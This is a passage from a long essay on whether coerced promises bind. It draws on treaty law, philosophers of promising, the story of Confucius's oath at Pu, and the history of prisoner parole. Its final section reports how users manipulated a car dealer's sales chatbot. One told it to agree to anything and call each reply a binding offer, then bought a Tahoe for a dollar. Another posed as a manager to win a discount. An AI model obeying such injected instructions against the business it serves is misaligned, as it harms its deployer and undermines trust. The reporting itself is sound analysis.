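Treaties are the hardest case, because many wars end when the losing side signs from fear of something worse. In 321 BCE the Samnites, a people of southern Italy, defeated a Roman army at the Caudine Forks, and the two consuls made peace. According to Cicero, the Romans handed the consuls over to the Samnites, together with two tribunes who had approved the treaty, to annul it. One of the consuls, Spurius Postumius, proposed this himself.

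The Romans justified rejecting the treaty by saying that the consuls had made it without the approval of the Senate and people. In Cicero's account, they did not argue that the Samnites had forced the treaty on them, although Cicero could have cited his own rule about intimidation. Lack of authority was a safer argument for a state that regularly imposed treaties on others. Surrendering the consuls also gave the Samnites something in return, but much less than they had given up by releasing the Roman army, which Rome did not offer to send back to the place where it had been beaten.

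The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has separate rules for coercing a state's representative and coercing the state itself. Under article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if someone obtained it by coercing its representative through acts or threats against him. Cao Mo's threat with a sword at Ke would come under this rule. Under article 52, a treaty is void if one side obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. This rule would apply to an oath extracted by an invading army, such as the one Jin forced on Zheng at Xi, if the invasion was unlawful.

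Without the condition about the Charter, force would always make a treaty void, and a country that had defended itself successfully could never get a binding peace from the aggressor. It would then have less reason to stop fighting. Hobbes's weaker prince has to keep his promise for much the same reason. Earlier international law generally accepted this reasoning and upheld treaties that a victor imposed on a beaten state, except when the negotiators themselves had been threatened. Article 52 instead makes validity depend on whether the force was lawful, so an aggressor gains nothing from a treaty it imposes, but its victim may still impose terms after defeating it.

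This is Locke's "without right" applied to states, and it has the same practical difficulty, which is that somebody must decide who was in the wrong. Governments at war almost always say they are defending themselves. The Convention also does not apply to earlier treaties, so it did not undo those that Britain and France had forced on the Qing court by 1860.

Treaties obtained by unlawful force are void under the Convention, whereas contracts made under threat are normally only voidable. A threatened traveller can therefore keep a bad bargain if it suits him, but a beaten country cannot simply confirm its treaty, even though it might prefer a bad peace to another war. The stricter rule protects a state that is still afraid of its neighbour and may confirm the treaty for the same reason that it signed. The two sides have to negotiate again after the threat has ended, and the weaker one can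 then refuse.

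## What recent philosophers say remains of a coerced promise

The law of duress has tests for when a threat cancels a promise, but philosophers still disagree about why a threat should cancel one. On a common view, a promise binds because the promisor chose to be bound. Confucius also chose, probably sensibly, since refusing meant more fighting. If choosing creates the obligation, it is not obvious why choosing out of fear should remove it. David Hume found even ordinary promises mysterious. In a passage reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compared them to transubstantiation, because in both cases words said with a certain intention supposedly change what something is.

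### Choosing at gunpoint

Gilbert (1993), in *Agreements, Coercion, and Obligation*, rejects the quickest solution to the problem of coerced promises, which is to deny that a threatened person really chooses. Gilbert compares two cases in which Betty signs a contract for a house she does not want to buy. In one, a trickster covers up the contract so that she thinks she is giving him her autograph, and she never decides to buy anything. In the other, somebody holds a gun to her head. She may hate signing, but she knows what she is doing and decides to do it. Gilbert cites the English judge Lord Scarman, who described duress as the "intentional submission" of someone who sees no other practical choice.

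A lack of alternatives does not cancel a promise. In *On Coerced Promises*, Chwang imagines a diabetic who urgently needs sugar and promises to pay a shopkeeper tomorrow for orange juice today. The diabetic can hardly refuse, but he still owes the money. A mugger's victim is in a different position because the mugger created the danger himself to get something out of her.

Hawley (2017), in *Coercion and Lies*, prefers to call forced promises "pseudo-promises", which lack the normal significance of real ones. Some of the apparent opposition between this view and Gilbert's is verbal, since Hawley also thinks that we can judge what people say and do under coercion. Chwang accepts that forced promises are real promises and asks the more useful question of whether they give the promisor any new moral reason to act.

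Chwang isolates the promise by describing a mugger whose victim has no cash. The mugger makes her promise to post him some money the next day, and then leaves the country for good. If the mugger could come back and kill her for not paying, he would still be forcing her to pay, only more slowly, and the promise would add little. Chwang thinks real cases rarely remove the threat so completely. Pu nearly does, because once Confucius was well down the road, the rebels had no apparent means of punishing him for turning towards Wei, so only the oath stood in his way.

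### Rules that would let coercers collect

Thomas Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. His principle about promises, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), applies to someone who voluntarily leads another person to expect something of him, knowing that the other wants to be sure of it. He must then do it unless the other releases him or he has some special justification. Notes on the book in Pomona College's *Hume, Kant, & Nietzsche Spring 2023* (2023) point out that Scanlon's principles all depend on the expectation the promisor creates.

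The rebels at Pu opened the gate because they expected Confucius to stay away. If he owed them nothing, it must be because he did not create this expectation voluntarily. But he decided to swear, as Betty decided to sign, so "voluntarily" has to mean something like "free from wrongful pressure". Scanlon's general test can explain why the principle should include that condition. Without it, anyone willing to make threats could acquire a right to other people's money or service, and the people he might threaten could reasonably reject a principle that allowed this.

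A captive might, however, reject the opposite rule, that no forced promise binds, because a captor who can get nothing from him today would have less reason to keep him alive. Chwang replies that a mugger who knew promises were worthless might simply walk away from a victim without cash. He adds that if some forced promises did count, muggers would have a reason to make their threats bad enough to qualify. He compares the rule to refusing to negotiate with hostage-takers, which may lead to deaths in one case but save more lives later. This is a good answer about muggers, who can choose whether to rob anyone, but it is weaker in wars and sieges, where armies take prisoners for other reasons and then have to decide what to do with them.

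Chwang's own explanation is simpler. Promising is useful because it lets people take on obligations by themselves, and a person with a gun in her face is not doing that. He compares promising to consent. If a parent bullies a child into agreeing to have her tonsils out, the surgeon may have good reasons to operate, but the child's agreement is not one of them. The comparison is persuasive, but it assumes that giving permission and taking on a duty work alike, which someone who thinks forced promises bind would probably deny.

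### Whom the threat wrongs

David Owens thinks that a promise not only tells the promisee what to expect but also gives them authority over the promisor. If I promise to meet you at noon, you can hold me to it or let me off. Duress raises the question of how anyone could gain such authority by making threats. Owens took this up in *Duress, Deception, and the Validity of a Promise* (2007). In the abstract on PhilPeople, he defines an invalid promise as one that the promisor can break without wronging the promisee, and describes two explanations of how duress makes a promise invalid. On the fault account, duress invalidates a promise when the promisee acted wrongly in using it to get the promise, and on the injury account, when the promisee wronged the promisor by doing so.

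In an example of Chwang's, Amber wants to offer Beatrice a job but is too lazy to take her the contract, so she forces a passer-by, Carrie, at gunpoint to deliver it. Beatrice signs. Amber acted wrongly in getting the promise that way, so the fault account seems to release Beatrice. But Amber wronged Carrie, not Beatrice, and Chwang thinks Beatrice still has to keep her word. The injury account gives that result, which is a good reason to prefer it. That account also fits the wording of the Jiayu, in which Confucius objects that the rebels forced a covenant on *him* (要我以盟).

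One could object that a wrong calls for an apology or compensation but does not necessarily make the victim's promise worthless. Owens's idea of authority suggests the reply that, if the promise held, the victim would need his attacker's permission to escape the effects of the attack. Even if he received damages, he would remain subject to the attacker in this way until the promise was cancelled.

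Not every threat wrongs the person who gives in to it. Owens thinks a child's promise to behave can bind even if the parents got it by threatening punishment, and that the same is true of a criminal's promise to a judge to reform. The second example is close to the case of Muniu, who lost a lawsuit and had to swear to make no more trouble. Chwang objects that parents and judges are really forcing good behaviour, since they can still punish the person later. He also argues that if they are entitled to punish, proposing not to do so in exchange for a promise is an offer rather than a threat, and so does not coerce.

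This reply makes Chwang's position less bold than it first appears. He says coerced promises never have moral force, but he does not count a promise as coerced if the other side had a right to do what it proposed. He and Owens can therefore agree that Muniu's oath binds and that a robbery victim's promise does not. They disagree mainly about what to call the judge's demand, and both need an account of which threats are wrongful.

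### Wrongful threats and hard bargaining

All bargaining involves some pressure, because each side can walk away. In *Coercion* (1987), Alan Wertheimer proposed a test for when pressure amounts to coercion. A proposal coerces someone only if refusing it would leave him worse off than he has a right to be, because the proposer would violate his rights or fail in a duty to him. A prosecutor who offers to drop a serious charge in exchange for a guilty plea to a lesser one puts the defendant under great pressure. But if the prosecutor is entitled to bring the serious charge, the defendant has no right to be free of it, and the offer does not coerce him.

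A commercial case, *Austin Instrument v. Loral Corporation* (1971), shows where hard bargaining ends. Loral was supplying the US Navy and depended on parts from Austin. Shortly before a delivery was due, Austin threatened to break its contract unless Loral paid more and gave it a second contract on very good terms. Loral gave in because it could not replace Austin without losing money and harming its reputation with the Navy. Austin's threat went beyond hard bargaining because Loral had a right to the delivery. Refusing to take on new work at the old price would have been hard bargaining, since Loral had no right to that work.

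Blackmail is a hard case for this test. A blackmailer may be free to publish the true story he threatens to reveal, yet most people still think his victim owes him nothing. One can answer that everyone has a right not to have to buy another person's silence, but that right seems invented to save the test. The test works best where people already agree about who is entitled to what.

*Coercion and coercive offers* (2026), a course handout on Wertheimer, stresses his view that what counts as coercion depends on why we are asking. The facts that make a contract voidable may differ from those that make a defendant not guilty. So the danger to Confucius's disciples might excuse him for swearing the oath, but that would not settle whether it bound him afterwards.

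Whether the rebels' proposal at Pu was coercive depends on what we compare it with. Robert Nozick distinguished a predictive baseline, which is what would otherwise have happened, from a moral one, which is what should have happened. Confucius's release was a benefit by the predictive baseline, but not by the moral one if he had a right to use the road. David Zimmerman argued that an offer can coerce when the person making it has blocked a situation the other would have preferred, as the rebels had. Chwang reserves the word "coercion" for threats, and prefers to say that such a person commits two separate wrongs, blocking the preferred situation and then exploiting the result.

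Wertheimer's test is also useful because both sides at Pu could complain of force. Gongliang Ru had frightened the rebels into making terms, so they might say they let Confucius go under duress. Whether that complaint holds again depends on whether the party had a right to pass. If it did, Gongliang Ru was defending Confucius, and if it did not, he was resisting a lawful arrest.

### An obligation that survives coercion

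Gilbert thinks that an agreement made under a wrongful threat can still create an obligation. Her argument depends on what an agreement is. Suppose Mike proposes to walk the dog at three if Jane feeds it at five, and Jane says "That's fine." Gilbert thinks that their duties start and lapse together because they have made a single joint decision. Philosophers usually treat this as an exchange of promises, but two separate promises would leave Jane obliged to feed the dog even if Mike broke his.

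An individual can drop his own decision whenever he likes, but a joint decision can be dropped only with the consent of everyone who made it. Gilbert compares a joint decision to a lock with two keys, an image she takes from the philosopher John Deigh. Each party is therefore answerable to the other, and she thinks this is what obligation means in an agreement. Since a person can openly express willingness to join such a decision even at gunpoint, on her account coerced agreements oblige too.

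Gilbert's example is Ben, who agrees to marry Emily because her father is aiming a shotgun at him. The father has no moral right to the marriage and could not complain about Ben's character if Ben backed out. Ben may have no moral duty to go through with it, but he has still agreed, and backing out would break the agreement. In another case, an intruder with a knife makes Emily agree to sit still while he ransacks the house. Gilbert thinks Emily may have a moral duty to escape as soon as he leaves the room. Hobbes also held that forced agreements oblige, but Gilbert, unlike him, leaves entirely open whether people should keep them.

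Chwang denies that a coerced promise leaves any duty to keep it. He imagines that Johnny has trampled another child's sandcastle and that his mother threatens to shoot him unless he promises to apologise. Johnny ought to apologise whether or not he promised. If he doesn't, Chwang says, he has done wrong by not apologising but has not done a second wrong by breaking his promise.

Gilbert can answer that Chwang is counting moral wrongs, while she is describing something else. She contrasts obligations from agreements with duties that disappear when circumstances change. If Sally sees a child break an arm, she ought to help. But if someone nearby then has a heart attack, she ought to help that person instead, and nobody would say that she violated a duty to the child. An obligation from an agreement doesn't disappear in this way. Someone who agreed to attend a party but misses it to save a life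 still breaks his agreement, even though he is right to do so.

Gilbert's answer is consistent, but it gives the obligation from a forced agreement little practical effect. If the coercer cannot complain and the victim may have no moral duty to perform, it is hard to say how much the obligation should weigh against even a small inconvenience. Gilbert leaves this to judgment. Still, her view makes sense of Adam Smith's feeling that a man loses some honour by breaking his word to a highwayman. It would also have required Confucius to answer Zigong differently. He could have said that he had broken a covenant for good reason, but by calling it forced he implied that it had never bound him.

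### Surrender

John Deigh made a narrower exception in "Promises under Fire" (2002). According to Chwang, Deigh argued that surrender is the only kind of coerced promise with moral force. A beaten army surrenders to avoid destruction, but most people would think it treacherous if its soldiers waved a white flag and then fired on the enemy who came to accept their surrender.

Chwang answers with the dilemma he uses against Owens. If the winning side has a right to go on fighting until it destroys its enemy, its terms are an offer, and the promise binds because nobody coerced it. If it has no such right, its terms are a wrongful threat. In his example, French citizens under German occupation debate whether to resist. One says that when France surrendered, it promised not to fight, and another replies that Germany had no right to threaten France with annihilation. Chwang finds this reply perfectly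 reasonable. He also notes that real victors keep enough weapons to enforce a surrender and do not rely on the promise.

A defender of surrender can reply that soldiers in the field cannot settle whose war is just. If the white flag bound only the side in the wrong, few soldiers would risk accepting it, and more people on both sides would die. This argument explains why a false surrender is wrong even in a just war. It does not show that a whole nation must obey an unjust conqueror for years, so the French citizen can accept the argument and still join the resistance.

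Nobody surrendered at Pu, and it was the men of Pu who had become frightened. But the covenant did end a fight, so the argument about white flags would forbid Confucius's party to attack when the rebels opened the gate. It is much less clear that the argument covers where he went next. His advice to the duke is an intermediate case, because he did not attack the rebels himself but recommended that someone else do so, apparently soon after they had stopped fighting him.

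### Promises that the victim proposes

Seana Shiffrin thinks it matters who thought of the promise. In *Speech Matters* (2014), she argues that some forced promises have moral force even though the coercer has no right to demand performance. *Lying, Reciprocity, and Free Speech* (2019) restates the argument with the example of a racketeer who demands $500 a week from a shop-owner for protection against arson. If the shop-owner promises to pay, she makes what Shiffrin calls a scripted promise, one whose terms the coercer dictated, and it has no force. But suppose she refuses, says she needs a new clerk, and promises the racketeer that she will hire his son if he leaves the shop alone. Shiffrin thinks the shop-owner has substantial moral reasons to keep this promise because she initiated it herself.

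Shiffrin's reasons concern what such a promise can achieve. The victim helps write the settlement, and the racketeer has to recognise her as a person with a point of view. If she keeps her word, she gives him some basis for trust and shows him that his misconduct has not put him outside moral life altogether. Shiffrin does not want courts to enforce these promises, because that would lend the community's power to the coercer.

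In Sima Qian's account the rebels set the terms at Pu, so Confucius's promise was scripted for him and Shiffrin's argument gives him no reason to keep it. At Xi, the Zheng minister Zisi answered Jin's draft of the covenant with a pledge of his own, so on Shiffrin's view Zheng had more reason to keep Zisi's version than Jin's.

Shiffrin's view has the odd consequence that a captive clever enough to talk his captors into milder terms takes on an obligation, while one who simply repeats their words does not. She can accept this because she thinks the clever captive has exercised a power the other never had. He has also got terms he can live with in return.

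Saprai argues in *Promising Under Duress* that Shiffrin should have given up the dominant view altogether. By Shiffrin's account, Saprai holds that even a scripted promise gives the coercer some right to performance, though other considerations can outweigh that right. Saprai's evidence is that contracts made under duress are voidable rather than void, which suggests that the law treats them as having something worth preserving.

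Shiffrin asks what could outweigh this right if the coercion itself does not. A change of mind cannot, or the promise would be no more than an intention. If a large loss to the victim is enough, the right hardly matters, because keeping a promise worth extorting nearly always involves one. If only a ruinous loss is enough, a coercer can profit by demanding a lot but stopping short of ruin. She explains differently why the law makes a coerced contract voidable rather than void. When Austin forced a second contract on Loral, Loral might later have decided that it wanted the goods. A voidable contract let Loral hold Austin to the deal or cancel it, while a void one would have been useless to it.

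Shiffrin's question about costs is a strong objection to Saprai, and her explanation of the legal rule seems right. That explanation also makes voidability poor evidence that a coerced person owes anything, whether in American law or in the Gongyang commentators' remark that a forced covenant "may be broken". Owens and Rae Langton have also criticised her book, and Shiffrin (2020) replies to them in *Back-Door Lies and Promising Under Coercion*.

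### Promises obtained by deception

A threatened person usually knows what he is promising and why, but a deceived person lacks some of that knowledge, and how much she lacks matters. The Betty who thought she was signing an autograph did not agree to buy a house, so on Gilbert's view she has no obligation to buy it. If the trickster had told her instead that the house had a sound roof, she would have known that she was buying it and would have decided to, though for a bad reason. Under American contract law, a person who reasonably had no idea what she was signing has made no contract, while one who signed because of a lie about the facts can normally cancel.

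Suppose the men of Pu had made no threats but had told Confucius, falsely, that Duke Ling was dead and that his successor was killing visitors from Lu. If Confucius had then gratefully promised to stay out of Wei, he would have acted more freely than he did under threat, but he would have known much less about what he was giving up. Owens's two accounts cover both this case and duress. On the injury account, the promise is invalid because the men of Pu wronged Confucius by lying to get it. On Gilbert's account, he would presumably still have an obligation because he did decide to promise, although the lie would be a good reason to break the promise.

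The victim of a threat knows from the start that he has a complaint, but a deceived person may keep his promise for years before he finds out, and other people may meanwhile make plans that depend on it. It can also be harder to say who is at fault for a false belief. Shiffrin points out that a listener sometimes forms one by misinterpreting what he heard, and that it may be a complicated question whether the speaker should have prevented it. If Confucius had merely misunderstood a rumour he heard at the gate, the rebels would not have wronged him, and he could not blame them for his promise.

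### What each view leaves owing to the men of Pu

The table shows how these arguments apply to the Shiji's account, in which the rebels set the terms and then kept their side of the bargain.

| View | Is anything owed to the rebels? | What? | Why? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scanlon | No, if the pressure was wrongful | Nothing | People could reasonably reject a rule that rewards threats |
| Chwang | No, if they had no right to hold him | Nothing | He did not take on the obligation by himself |
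| Owens's injury account | No, if they wronged him | Nothing | They cannot gain authority over him by wronging him |
| Wertheimer's test | Only if they had a right to hold him | Staying out of Wei | His release was then more than he was entitled to |
| Gilbert | Yes | Staying out of Wei, unless he had good reason to go | A forced agreement is still a joint decision |
| Deigh on surrender | Perhaps | Not attacking as they let him out | Fighting could hardly stop if such signals meant nothing |
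| Shiffrin | No | Nothing | They dictated the promise |
| Saprai | Yes, to some extent | Staying out of Wei, unless something outweighs it | Even a dictated promise gives some right to performance |

There were also people in Pu who were not rebels. Chwang imagines a case in which Arnold forces Bill to promise to help Charlie move house, and Charlie knows nothing about the threat. Chwang says the promise itself has no force, but Charlie's innocent reliance on it gives Bill a moral reason to help. Shiffrin also allows that innocent people's reliance can matter.

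Confucius told the duke only four or five people in Pu needed attacking. If he was right, most of the inhabitants had not forced him to promise, and some may have counted on his oath to keep the duke's army away. He would then have owed them at least some thought about what an attack would do to them, even if he owed the ringleaders nothing. But people who wanted to be rid of the Gongshu clan may have hoped he would break his word.

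## Whether a captive's promise can be sincere and believed

Even if Confucius owed the men of Pu nothing, he may have lied to them. Someone who breaks a promise has not lied if he meant to keep it when he made it, and someone can also lie in making a promise that he ends up keeping. If Confucius had planned all along to go to Wei and a flood had then closed the road, he would have kept his oath but would still have lied when he swore it. His answers to Zigong concern only whether the oath had any force, so they don't show whether he intended to keep it when he swore it at the gate.

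### What Confucius meant at the gate

Confucius may have meant to stay out of Wei and then changed his mind, or he may have meant to go there all along. He may already have believed, as he later told Zigong, that a forced oath isn't binding, but he could have believed that with either plan. A promise normally conveys that the speaker both intends to do something and accepts an obligation to do it. A captive who considers forced oaths void can't sincerely accept the obligation, but he can still intend to do what he says, perhaps because the other road looks safer.

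On a strict view of lying, it is always wrong to say something you believe is false to make someone else believe it. Immanuel Kant applied this even to a murderer who asks where his intended victim is hiding. On a lenient view, some listeners have no right to the truth. The rabbis who let people vow falsely to robbers may have thought something like this. The seventeenth-century Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius counted a false statement as a lie only if it violated a right of the listener.

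| Confucius's state of mind | Strict view | Lenient view |
|---|---|---|
| Meant to stay out of Wei, then changed his mind | No lie | No lie |
| Meant to go to Wei all along | A lie | Allowed, if the rebels had no right to hold him |
| Thought the oath had no force, but meant to stay away | No lie about his plans, though he only pretended to bind himself | No lie about his plans, and the pretence is allowed on the same condition |
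| Thought the oath had no force, and meant to go | A lie | Allowed, on the same condition |

The rebels opened the gate because of what Confucius swore, and he could see that they were relying on it. This counts against a defense some might offer, that he deceived nobody because everyone knows that words spoken under threat don't reliably show what a person intends.

Sima Qian does not report Confucius's thoughts, but the most natural reading is that Confucius never meant to keep the oath. In Legge's retelling, in Project Gutenberg's *The Chinese Classics*, Confucius had decided to return to Wei before he reached Pu, and afterwards he "continued his route". To have sworn sincerely, he would have had to give up that destination at the gate and take it up again almost at once, though nothing new had happened. He also already knew when he swore that the rebels were forcing him, which was his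 later excuse for breaking the oath. That isn't proof, since people often think of their excuses afterwards. Zigong seems to have taken the oath seriously, so Confucius had probably not told him that it was a trick.

Confucius had handled pressure more carefully in Lu, according to a story in the Analects about the strongman Yang Hu. Yang Hu wanted Confucius in his service and sent him a pig, which obliged Confucius to visit and thank him. Confucius went when he thought Yang Hu would be out, but met him on the road. Yang Hu asked whether a man who leaves his country in confusion can be called benevolent, and whether one who keeps missing his chance of office can be called wise. Confucius said no to both, and then said, "Right; I will go into office." He took office only after Yang Hu had fled the state.

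Legge saw only "a somewhat questionable dexterity" in this, though he reports that Chinese writers praised it. Confucius let Yang Hu hope for something he would not get, but what he said was true or at least came true. Neither version of the Pu story contains such careful wording. On the strict view, Confucius lied at Pu if he meant to go to Wei.

The lenient view adds little to Confucius's defense. Grotius allowed lying to an enemy but not making a false promise to one, because he thought that a promise gives even an enemy a new right. Locke would answer that a promise gives no right to someone who had no right to extort it. The lenient view therefore clears Confucius only if the rebels had no right to hold him, and for Locke that condition also decides whether the oath bound him.

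Swearing falsely can also harm the swearer, whatever rights the enemy has. Balthazar Ayala, a sixteenth-century military lawyer quoted in Brown's *Prisoner of War Parole* (1998), warned that a general who treats oaths lightly will be unable to rely on his enemy's word or his own men's loyalty. Confucius commanded no army, but he was supposed to be teaching trustworthiness to the disciples who watched him swear.

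### Schelling's kidnapper

A captor who expects captives to lie will not accept their promises, which is bad for captives too. Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise silence, but even though both are desperate to make the promise binding, they may not find a way, because the prisoner can talk as soon as he is free. Schelling suggests the extreme remedy of giving the kidnapper material for blackmail. The prisoner can confess to something he has already done or, if there is nothing to confess, do something compromising in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper can then let him go and threaten to expose him if he talks.

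Schelling makes the same point about companies. Textbooks list the "right" to be sued among a corporation's privileges. Although nobody wants to be sued, this gives a company the power to make a promise, because few people would lend it money or sign a contract with it if they could not take it to court. A captive whose word nobody can enforce or trust lacks that power.

The curse in the covenant gave the rebels at Pu a reason to believe Confucius's promise to stay away from Wei, if they thought that spirits would strike him down for breaking it. They would have lost that reason if he had told them what he later told Zigong, that spirits do not listen to forced covenants. His view helped him only because the rebels did not share it or did not know that he held it. They could also have kept a disciple or some of Gongliang Ru's chariots as security, but Sima Qian does not mention this.

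An invented example shows how confident the rebels had to be before releasing Confucius. Suppose they lose 2 units by holding him, in food, guards and the risk of another fight. After releasing him, they lose nothing if he keeps his promise and 5 units if he breaks it. Let p be the probability they assign to his keeping it.

1. The expected cost of releasing him is 0 × p + 5 × (1 − p), or 5(1 − p).
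2. They release him only if this is less than the cost of holding him, so 5(1 − p) < 2.
3. Dividing by 5 gives 1 − p < 0.4, so p must be above 0.6.

If the captors think he is 90 per cent likely to keep his word, releasing him carries an expected loss of 0.5, and they let him go. If they put the chance at 30 per cent, the expected loss is 3.5, and they hold him. If they believe that captives always ignore forced promises, they put the chance at 0, and no oath will persuade them to release him.

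The answer also depends on the rebels' other losses. If Gongliang Ru's fighting raised their loss from holding Confucius from 2 to 4, they would need p to be only just above 0.2, so a captive who is troublesome to hold can win release with a less credible promise. If holding him meant a loss of more than 5, they would do best to let him go without any promise. But if they could kill him at a loss of 1, they would spare him only if p was above 0.8, so he would need a much more credible promise.

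None of this proves that forced promises bind. The rebels had to predict whether Confucius would keep his word, and he might have done so from pride or fear even if he owed them nothing. The example does show that by breaking his oath he used up trust that other captives also relied on, so the next traveller stopped at Pu would have found it harder to talk his way out.

### When a reliable captive is worth capturing

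A reputation for keeping forced promises gives others a reason to extract them. Suppose a gang spends 1 to seize a traveller and gains 3 if he later pays the ransom he promised. If he pays with probability p, the gang's average profit is 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third. The gang makes an average of 1.7 per seizure if travellers keep their word nine times in ten, but loses 0.4 if they do so only twice in ten. Duke Huan's reputation for keeping his word at Ke similarly encouraged a later threat against another ruler.

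Schelling also suggests a "perhaps impractical" law to make kidnapping unprofitable, which would confine all interested friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred. A kidnapper who could not reach the victim's family could not expect a ransom. The law would discourage future kidnappings, but it would be terrible for a victim already in captivity.

The gang, like Chwang's muggers, would stop if forced promises became worthless, but the rebels at Pu had another motive. If letting Confucius pass freely would also have meant a loss of 5 for them, because he would have gone to Wei and helped the duke, they would have stopped him even with no hope of a reliable promise, since holding him meant a loss of only 2. The rebels would then have captured him even if people generally ignored forced oaths, and they would have held him in Pu.

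### Prisoners on parole

Armies have long relied on captives' promises through parole, releasing a prisoner of war in return for his word not to fight them. Brown traces the practice back to Carthage, where Hamilcar freed Numidian captives who promised never again to bear arms against the city. If a medieval knight broke his word to his captor, the captor could sue him in a court of chivalry or hang his coat of arms upside down at a tournament, and the knight could take no part in knightly life until he cleared his name. But even after giving his word, a knight could escape from a captor who killed prisoners or let them die of ill-treatment.

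Captors learned to specify what they wanted. In 1776 the American Congress wrote a parole that required captured British officers to stay within six miles of a place they chose and not to give America's enemies any intelligence, "directly or indirectly". A similar clause at Pu would have barred Confucius from reporting to Duke Ling on the mood of the town. The Lieber Code, the rules of war that the Union army adopted in 1863 during the American Civil War, was looser. As reproduced in Iron Brigader's *Lieber Code of 1863*, it allowed a paroled officer to train recruits at home or do civil and diplomatic work, but he could face death if he broke his parole by returning to active service. If his government disapproved of the parole, he had to go back into captivity, and he was free of his promise only if his captors refused to take him. Confucius treated himself as free without offering to go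 back.

Brown attributes parole's success to honour and fear. During the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could strip an officer of his commission for breaking parole, imprison him or send him back to France. British officers who escaped had to tell a board whether they had been on parole at the time. These rules are the best evidence that a captive's word can be trusted once he is out of his captor's reach. Britain was willing to lose the service of its own officers to keep their promises believable, much as the company in Schelling's example gains by being open to lawsuits.

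The record of paroled prisoners elsewhere is worse. Under the Dix-Hill Cartel of 1862, the two sides in the American Civil War agreed to release prisoners, who were not to fight again until their side freed an enemy prisoner in exchange. The arrangement lasted ten months. Union generals paroled 37,000 Confederates after the battles at Vicksburg and Port Hudson, and the Union then found some of them back in combat. Broken promises contributed to the collapse, as did the Confederacy's refusal to treat captured Black soldiers as prisoners of war. Emily Crawford, a legal scholar writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies POW Volume Symposium*, finds that violations were common under parole systems generally, and that armies had largely given up parole by 1914.

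Brown argues that parole must have worked to some extent, or it would not have lasted. But captors sometimes release prisoners because they cannot keep them. In the War of 1812, many privateers, which were privately owned armed ships, let their captives go without a parole agreement because the men took up space and ate the food. Boer guerrillas, who had nowhere to hold prisoners, went on paroling British soldiers around 1900 even though the soldiers regularly broke their word. These captors were like rebels who lose more than 5 by holding Confucius, so we can infer little from their releases about whether they believed the promises.

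Parole also gives weak support to the view that a robber's victim must keep his word. Under article 21 of the third *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War* (1949), a captor may release a prisoner on parole only as far as the law of the prisoner's own state allows, and may not compel him to accept. A prisoner who refuses remains in captivity, which the law already permits. After taking Hong Kong and Singapore in the Second World War, the Japanese made thousands of Allied prisoners sign pledges not to escape, and the prisoners signed to avoid beatings. Brown does not count these as true paroles, because the prisoners got only relief from the beatings in return.

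Parole therefore shows that a captive can make a promise worth keeping when his captor may lawfully hold him and he is free to refuse. Whether Pu meets the first condition again depends on whether the rebels had a right to stop Confucius. Ayala would have said that Confucius owed nothing to captors who were not a "just and lawful enemy". Brown rejects that exception because it lets every released prisoner judge his own captor, as Confucius did.

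Grotius's defence of parole is also a good answer to the argument that Confucius's oath was void because he had a prior duty to Duke Ling. Grotius thought that a captive may gain his freedom by promising what the enemy already holds, since his country has lost him anyway. The duke could not have had Confucius's advice while Confucius was in Pu, so an oath to stay away took nothing from the duke that the rebels had not already taken. The answer is weaker if Gongliang Ru could have freed the group by fighting.

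The United States no longer lets its soldiers make such promises. Its Code of Conduct, which dates from 1955, includes the pledge "I will accept neither parole nor special favors from the enemy." In 1980, one critic of parole defended the ban by arguing that an enemy offers parole only when it benefits him. That is true of almost any bargain, and it does not show that the prisoner's side loses by accepting. Army and air force rules that Brown cites also allow exceptions to the ban. A senior officer among the prisoners may let one of them promise not to escape while getting medical treatment or working as a chaplain.

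*Bring Them Home*, a recent paper in favour of reviving parole, points out that banning soldiers from giving parole can endanger them. Troops behind enemy lines who capture a soldier may be unable to guard him, and if he cannot make a binding promise not to fight, they have a reason to kill him. To rely less on the prisoner's word, the paper proposes that a neutral country hold prisoners from both sides and, if one side's prisoners escape, release some of the other side's.

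The paper cites as a recent success the exchange in which Russia freed five Ukrainian commanders captured at Mariupol, who were to stay in Turkey until the war ended. But in July 2023 Ukraine's president flew home from Istanbul with all five, and Russia complained that Turkey and Ukraine had broken the agreement.

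## Who is bound when a company's AI is tricked into an agreement

At Pu, Confucius was pressured into swearing the oath and then had to decide whether to keep it. When a company uses a program to deal with customers, a customer can manipulate the program into making a promise, but the company has to decide whether to keep it. The program owns nothing, and nobody can sue it. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body that drafts model laws on trade, treats such systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. The promise can therefore bind only the business that runs the program, if it binds anyone.

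### A car for a dollar

In December 2023, visitors to the website of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealer, noticed that its sales chatbot ran on ChatGPT. Business Insider's *A car dealership added an AI chatbot to its site* (2023) reports that a software engineer got the chatbot to write computer code and posted the screenshots, and that other people then tried to turn it against the dealer. According to the AI Incident Database, one of them, Chris Bakke, told the chatbot to agree with anything the customer said, however ridiculous, and to end each reply by calling it a legally binding offer, with "no takesies backsies". Bakke then offered a dollar for a 2024 Chevy Tahoe, and the chatbot accepted in the words he had given it.

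According to The Decoder, Colin Fraser tried a subtler trick by pretending to be a manager at the dealership and telling the chatbot what deal to offer. The chatbot cut the price of a 2020 Chevrolet Trax from $18,633 to $17,300 and added a weekend at a resort.

Fullpath, the company that supplied the chatbot, shut it down on the dealer's site. Fullpath's chief executive said people had spent hours on such tricks and that far more of them had failed than succeeded. Business Insider added that the one-dollar sale was not legally binding, but gave no reason. The reason matters because a dealer might really have offered Fraser's price.

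### An honest customer

Air Canada had to pay for its chatbot's mistake in a case that involved no trick. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date the ticket was issued. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada's policy did not cover completed journeys. The chatbot's answer had linked to a page with the correct rule.

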